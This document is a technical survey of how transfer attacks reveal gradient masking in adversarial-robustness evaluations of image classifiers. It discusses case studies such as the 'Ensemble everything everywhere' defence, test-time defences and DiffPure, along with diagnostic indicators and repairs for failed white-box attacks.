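When a transfer attack breaks images that the white-box attack missed, the white-box search failed on those images and its result overstates robustness. If there are 50 such images in a test set of 1,000, the robust accuracy measured by the white-box attack is at least 5 percentage points too high.

This holds only if the transfer attack respected the budget. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) had to withdraw their first results in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* because each stage of their attack measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After ten stages, a pixel value could have changed by 80/255 under a budget of 8/255. They now save the finished images and check them with a separate program, a sensible precaution for any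 surprising result.

If the images pass that check, the white-box attack may have had too few iterations or an unlucky starting point. This is the likely explanation when the transfer attack breaks only a few extra images. A large gap in the number of images broken usually points to gradient masking.

### Why the target's own gradient can mislead

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before it classifies an image. Values of 99, 100 and 101 all become 96, so a tiny change to 100 has no effect and the gradient there is zero. Adding 8 gives 108, which becomes 112. If that produces a wrong label, an adversarial example exists within a budget of 8/255, but the gradient at 100 can't guide a white-box attack to it. A surrogate without the rounding step has a nonzero gradient, which may well lead a transfer attack to 108.

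*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "shattered gradients" for failures caused by a component that has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. When a network is very confident, its cross-entropy gradient vanishes, which has a similar effect.

Randomness makes white-box attacks harder even when every component is differentiable. If a model adds fresh noise to each input, its gradient changes from one calculation to the next, and a step that raises the loss under one sample of noise may lower it under another. If the classifier contains an optimisation loop, an attacker may approximate the gradient crudely or leave the loop out.

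Masking can occur without any of these features. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong masking in fully differentiable networks with a convolutional front end. A masked gradient can also be normal in size but point in a direction that doesn't help the attack. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) therefore proposes ways to measure the degree of masking, whereas most earlier tests only checked whether it was present.

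A surrogate can help in all these situations without being a close copy of the target, because its gradient only has to lead towards a weakness that the target still has.

### From a warning sign to an automatic flag

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues listed a black-box attack beating a white-box attack among the signs of gradient masking, and Carlini and colleagues included the comparison in their 2019 guidelines. A black-box attack should win only if the white-box attack uses its extra information poorly.

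The best-known example on RobustBench is the CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues. It replaces ReLU units with a rule that keeps only the largest activations in a layer. A slight change to the image can alter which activations are kept, making the output jump. Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, say that the approach deliberately relies on gradient masking.

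Successive evaluations found the defence much less robust than its developers had reported. The model classifies about 79.3% of unaltered images correctly, and an attack by Croce and colleagues eventually reduced its accuracy to 7.40%. The last column compares the drop in accuracy from each attack with the drop from that final attack.

| Evaluation | Accuracy left | Share of the final attack's effect |
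|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 52.4% | 37% |
| Targeted Auto-PGD, the best gradient attack | 32.34% | 65% |
| Square Attack, one run | 20.44% | 82% |
| AutoAttack | 18.50% | 85% |
| Square Attack, 30 restarts | 7.40% | 100% |

Because the Square Attack had outperformed targeted Auto-PGD, Croce and colleagues restarted it 30 times, which lowered accuracy by another 11.1 points. AutoAttack had shown that the published accuracy was far too high, but its own estimate was still more than twice the final one.

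Because of this case, Croce and colleagues added a warning to AutoAttack that appears when the Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. This is more than 20 additional images on the full CIFAR-10 test set. On a sample of 1,000, three images are enough to trigger the warning, so it is worth rerunning the evaluation with a different random seed. In 2021, the model by Xiao and colleagues was the only leaderboard entry with this warning.

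The Square Attack is a query attack, so this case does not involve transfer. The flag does not involve transfer either, because AutoAttack never computes examples on another model and tries them on the target. A defence that misleads both the gradient attacks and the Square Attack can therefore go unflagged, even if transferred examples would break it easily.

### Defences that transferred examples exposed

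"Ensemble everything everywhere" is a defence that feeds a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. It then combines predictions from several of the network's layers using an operation called CrossMax. CrossMax subtracts the highest score within each layer, then the highest score for each class across layers, and returns the third-highest remaining score for each class.

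Zhang and colleagues copied the defended model and replaced CrossMax with a simple average in the copy. They attacked the copy and transferred the resulting images to the real defence. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 test images with a budget of 8/255, averaged over ten runs because the model is randomised.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
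| PGD with 500 steps, on the defence itself | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the copy, transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Attacking the copy lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 21.4 points more than attacking the defence directly. CrossMax had therefore kept the direct attack from finding adversarial examples that work even with CrossMax on. This is probably because the third-highest score comes from a single layer, and a small change to the image can put a different layer in third place, whereas an average uses every layer and changes smoothly.

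The surrogate was the target with one part replaced, so the result depends on access that a real outsider would not have. The attack is best understood as a white-box attack with a transfer step. The same is partly true of attacks on test-time defences, which change the image or the network when an image arrives, without retraining the network. The original network, called the base model, is a natural surrogate for the defended one, but an outsider may also have it if it is public.

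Kulkarni and Weng tested three existing test-time defences in this way:

- CAAA changes each image to reinforce the label that the base model already prefers.
- SODEF inserts a block designed to dampen the effect of small perturbations.
- Hedge Defense changes the image to raise the combined cross-entropy loss over all classes.

They also tested their own defence, which uses one pass through the network to guess the class and a second pass with only the neurons most important to that class. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The base model is an adversarially trained ResNet-18. RayS is a query attack that uses only the predicted label. The last column gives the strongest single attack transferred from the base model.

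| Defence | AutoAttack | Square Attack | RayS | Best transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 52.50% | 59.23% | 59.94% | not applicable |
| CAAA | 75.51% | 78.51% | 60.14% | 52.51% |
| SODEF | 64.11% | 59.54% | 82.06% | 54.60% |
| Hedge Defense | 64.92% | not tested | 78.22% | 52.67% |
| Kulkarni and Weng's defence | 54.81% | 61.76% | 85.00% | 54.11% |

Measured with AutoAttack, CAAA adds 23 points of robustness, but transferred examples remove all of it. This is probably because the defence reinforces the base model's predicted label, which hardly ever changes that label, so an image that fools the base model also fools the defended one. The reinforcement does distort the scores, which misleads both the gradient attacks and the Square Attack. RayS, which does not use the scores, reduces accuracy almost as far as it does on the base model.

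The Square Attack exposed SODEF instead, leaving it with lower accuracy than AutoAttack did. AutoAttack includes its own Square Attack, so the separate run was presumably longer. The paper's text swaps the two query attacks' successes, but the figures above follow its tables. Neither query attack alone would have been enough to check both defences, whereas transferred examples exposed both of them and Hedge Defense as well.

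More computation did not reliably make up for the bad gradients. Kulkarni and Weng ran a stronger AutoAttack, with 200 steps per Auto-PGD run and extra restarts for all its components. Accuracy fell from 64.11% to 55.09% on SODEF, but only from 75.51% to 74.61% on CAAA.

The results of these tests also depend on what an attack returns when it fails. AutoAttack then has no adversarial example to pass on, which Pintor and colleagues identify as a source of flawed transfer evaluations. Kulkarni and Weng's transferred Auto-PGD attacks instead return the image with the highest loss, which may be close enough to the decision boundary for the defence to push it across. Against Hedge Defense, transferred AutoAttack examples left 61.24% accuracy, while those from targeted Auto-PGD left 52.67%.

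The evidence against DiffPure is less complete. This defence adds random noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove both the noise and any adversarial perturbation. Its developers claimed high white-box robustness. Zhao and colleagues transferred ImageNet examples to DiffPure with a budget of 16/255 and compared it with adversarially trained models. The table includes one of these models and gives error rates.

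| Attack | DiffPure | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 22.2% |
| PGD | 13.1% | 22.1% |
| CDA, which trains a network to generate perturbations | 62.0% | 26.0% |
| RFA, which uses an adversarially trained surrogate | 69.4% | 62.0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that DiffPure gives a false sense of security. CDA is better evidence for this than RFA, because it raised DiffPure's error rate by 53.7 points and the adversarially trained model's by only 3.8. RFA raised both models' error rates a lot, so some of its success against DiffPure may come from the large budget and the robust surrogate.

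Zhao and colleagues did not report a white-box attack on DiffPure at the same budget, and a good one might have broken more images than CDA or RFA did. Their results are a strong reason to re-evaluate DiffPure, but they do not show that its original white-box result was wrong at the budget its developers used.

### A losing transfer attack proves little

Researchers sometimes treat the opposite result, a white-box attack beating a transfer attack, as evidence that a model's gradients are not masked. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) tested networks that sample images unevenly, as the retina does. Examples transferred from an ordinary ResNet were far less effective than PGD run on the networks themselves, and they cited this as part of their evidence against gradient masking.

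But a transfer attack can also lose because it is weak. Suppose 800 of 1,000 images have an adversarial example within the budget. If the white-box attack finds 300 and the transfer attack finds 30, the white-box attack wins but still misses 500. A transfer attack this weak is quite possible with an ordinary surrogate, since Djilani and colleagues found that attacks using such surrogates broke fewer than 3% of images on robust ImageNet models.

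The choice of transfer attack also affects the check. Zhao and colleagues tested NRP, a defence that uses a trained network to clean images. Transferred PGD examples gave it an error rate of 78.9%, while CDA examples gave it only 3.9%. On DiffPure, CDA examples caused the higher error rate, so a researcher who tried only one of the two attacks would have missed the weakness of one defence.

Kulkarni and Weng's defence shows that a query check can be too reassuring. The Square Attack did worse than AutoAttack against it, which they took as a sign that gradients were useful. They also found that the loss surfaces were smooth and that accuracy fell close to zero as the budget grew. Transferred examples still beat AutoAttack by 0.7 points on the ResNet-18.

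The gap was larger on an adversarially trained WideResNet when Kulkarni and Weng removed the random noise that normally protects the defence's first prediction. Accuracy was 59.00% under AutoAttack, but adding transferred examples and other attacks reduced it to 56.12%, the same as the base model's, which erased the defence's apparent gain. They explain that an example that fools the base model also makes the first prediction wrong, so the second pass keeps the wrong neurons.

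The direct attack may have struggled because the defence multiplies the logits by 100 before turning them into that first guess, which can leave almost no gradient, as in the earlier example with large logits. With the noise restored, accuracy under all the attacks together was 57.46%, so the complete defence still gained 1.34 points.

When several white-box attacks share a weakness, their agreement is no more reliable than the result of one. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked networks that read marks on paper ballots. With a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to zero. PGD, Auto-PGD and the momentum attack MIM all failed to do this on a ResNet-20 when they used cross-entropy, because they followed the same uninformative gradient. MIM left 16% accuracy on one version of the network.

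Running an attack with an unlimited budget is a useful test because adversarial examples certainly exist, so any failure must be the attack's fault. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the attack works. Unbounded attacks on "Ensemble everything everywhere" produced images with recognisable features of the target class, which seemed to suggest that the defence's gradients were sound, but gradient attacks on it still failed at 8/255.

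Zhang and colleagues also used a test from Zimmermann and colleagues that replaces the model's final layer with one trained so that every test image has an adversarial example within a small perturbation budget. A sound attack should then succeed every time, but the attack in the original evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" succeeded on only 60% of the images. This test needs no surrogate and can reveal a weak white-box attack even when every transfer attack fails.

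### Finding out what went wrong

A transfer win reveals that the white-box attack failed but gives little information about why. Pintor and colleagues propose six indicators, each connected to a particular failure:

| What the researcher observes | Likely failure | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or its calculation returns an error | Shattered gradients | Substitute a differentiable approximation |
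| The loss varies by at least 10% on average between the image and nearby points | Random or noisy gradients | Average over the randomness |
| An earlier image fooled the model but the final one does not | The software discards successful examples | Return the best image found |
| The best loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten iterations | The attack stopped too soon | Use more iterations or larger steps |
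| The image fools a simplified copy but not the full defence | The attack ignores part of the defence | Attack a better approximation |
| An attack with no budget limit also fails | The search is stuck in a flat region | Change the loss |

The second indicator is based on the loss at 100 random points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 from the image. If the loss is 0.50 at the image and differs by 0.08 on average at those points, the variation is 16% and the indicator is positive. For the fourth indicator, "noticeably" means by at least 1% of the total improvement during the attack. If the loss improved by 1.5 overall and by 0.03 in the last ten iterations, the share is 2%, so the attack needs more iterations.

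The fifth indicator covers the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues saw. Some evaluations remove a component such as JPEG compression, attack the remaining network and report that the examples fail on the complete defence. That failure may only mean that the simplified copy was a poor surrogate. Removing CrossMax worked because the examples from the copy did transfer to the complete defence.

Pintor and colleagues recommend checking for shattered and noisy gradients on a small sample before running the full attack, since either would waste the computation, and doing the other checks afterwards. They compare the procedure to software testing because it can find known faults, but a clean result does not rule out a stronger attack.

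### Repairing the white-box attack

For random models, the standard repair is to average the gradient over several runs. Athalye and colleagues call this expectation over transformation. If r stands for the random choices inside the model, the attack uses

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x),y).$$

Suppose the gradient for one pixel value averages 1 but has a standard deviation of 5 between runs. If the variation is roughly normal, a single run gives the correct sign 58% of the time, an average of 20 runs 81%, and an average of 100 runs 98%. AutoAttack's version for randomised models averages 20 runs. Zhang and colleagues averaged up to 100 and found no consistent benefit beyond that. At 100 runs per step, a 100-step attack needs 10,000 gradients per image, about five times the maximum for standard AutoAttack.

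Because a random model's predictions can change between runs, Zhang and colleagues attacked every image, including those the model had already misclassified.

Some random models need less averaging than this. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, standard PGD worked well against randomised ensembles of ordinarily trained networks. The networks shared an architecture, so one adversarial example could fool all of them. An ensemble of more diverse networks resisted standard PGD, but AutoAttack was still effective against it.

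When a component has no useful derivative, the attacker can ignore its effect when computing the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did with denoising filters. In the rounding example, the attacker would still get the label for the rounded image, but would compute the gradient using only the network behind the rounding step. This often works better than deleting the component, because the attacker can check whether the current image fools the real defence.

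Sometimes a surrogate remains part of the repaired attack. *MUTEN* (2021) makes altered copies of the target without training them further, then attacks the copies and the original together. The copies may lack the original's gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues kept using their copy without CrossMax and also ran Auto-PGD on it with averaged gradients. Auto-PGD started with three times the permitted budget, then dropped to twice and finally to the permitted budget, so the search could find a promising direction before it had to stay within the limit. With 1,000 steps, this attack left 13.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 10.9% when an image counted as robust only if it survived both this attack and the best PGD attack.

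After such changes, the attack is a defence-specific adaptive attack, and the accuracy it leaves should replace AutoAttack's figure as the white-box reference. Suppose a transfer attack leaves "Ensemble everything everywhere" with 50% accuracy. It appears to beat the white-box attack when compared with AutoAttack's 61.8%, but the adaptive attack lowers accuracy much further, to 10.9%.

The automated search by Yao and colleagues showed that software can now do some of the work that Tramèr and colleagues thought required a person. Pintor and colleagues can automatically detect all six failures they describe, but they consider the last two repairs in their list hard to automate because both require a new loss or surrogate suited to the defence. Zhang and colleagues needed only existing techniques to break "Ensemble everything everywhere", but they had to work out that CrossMax was the part to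 replace.
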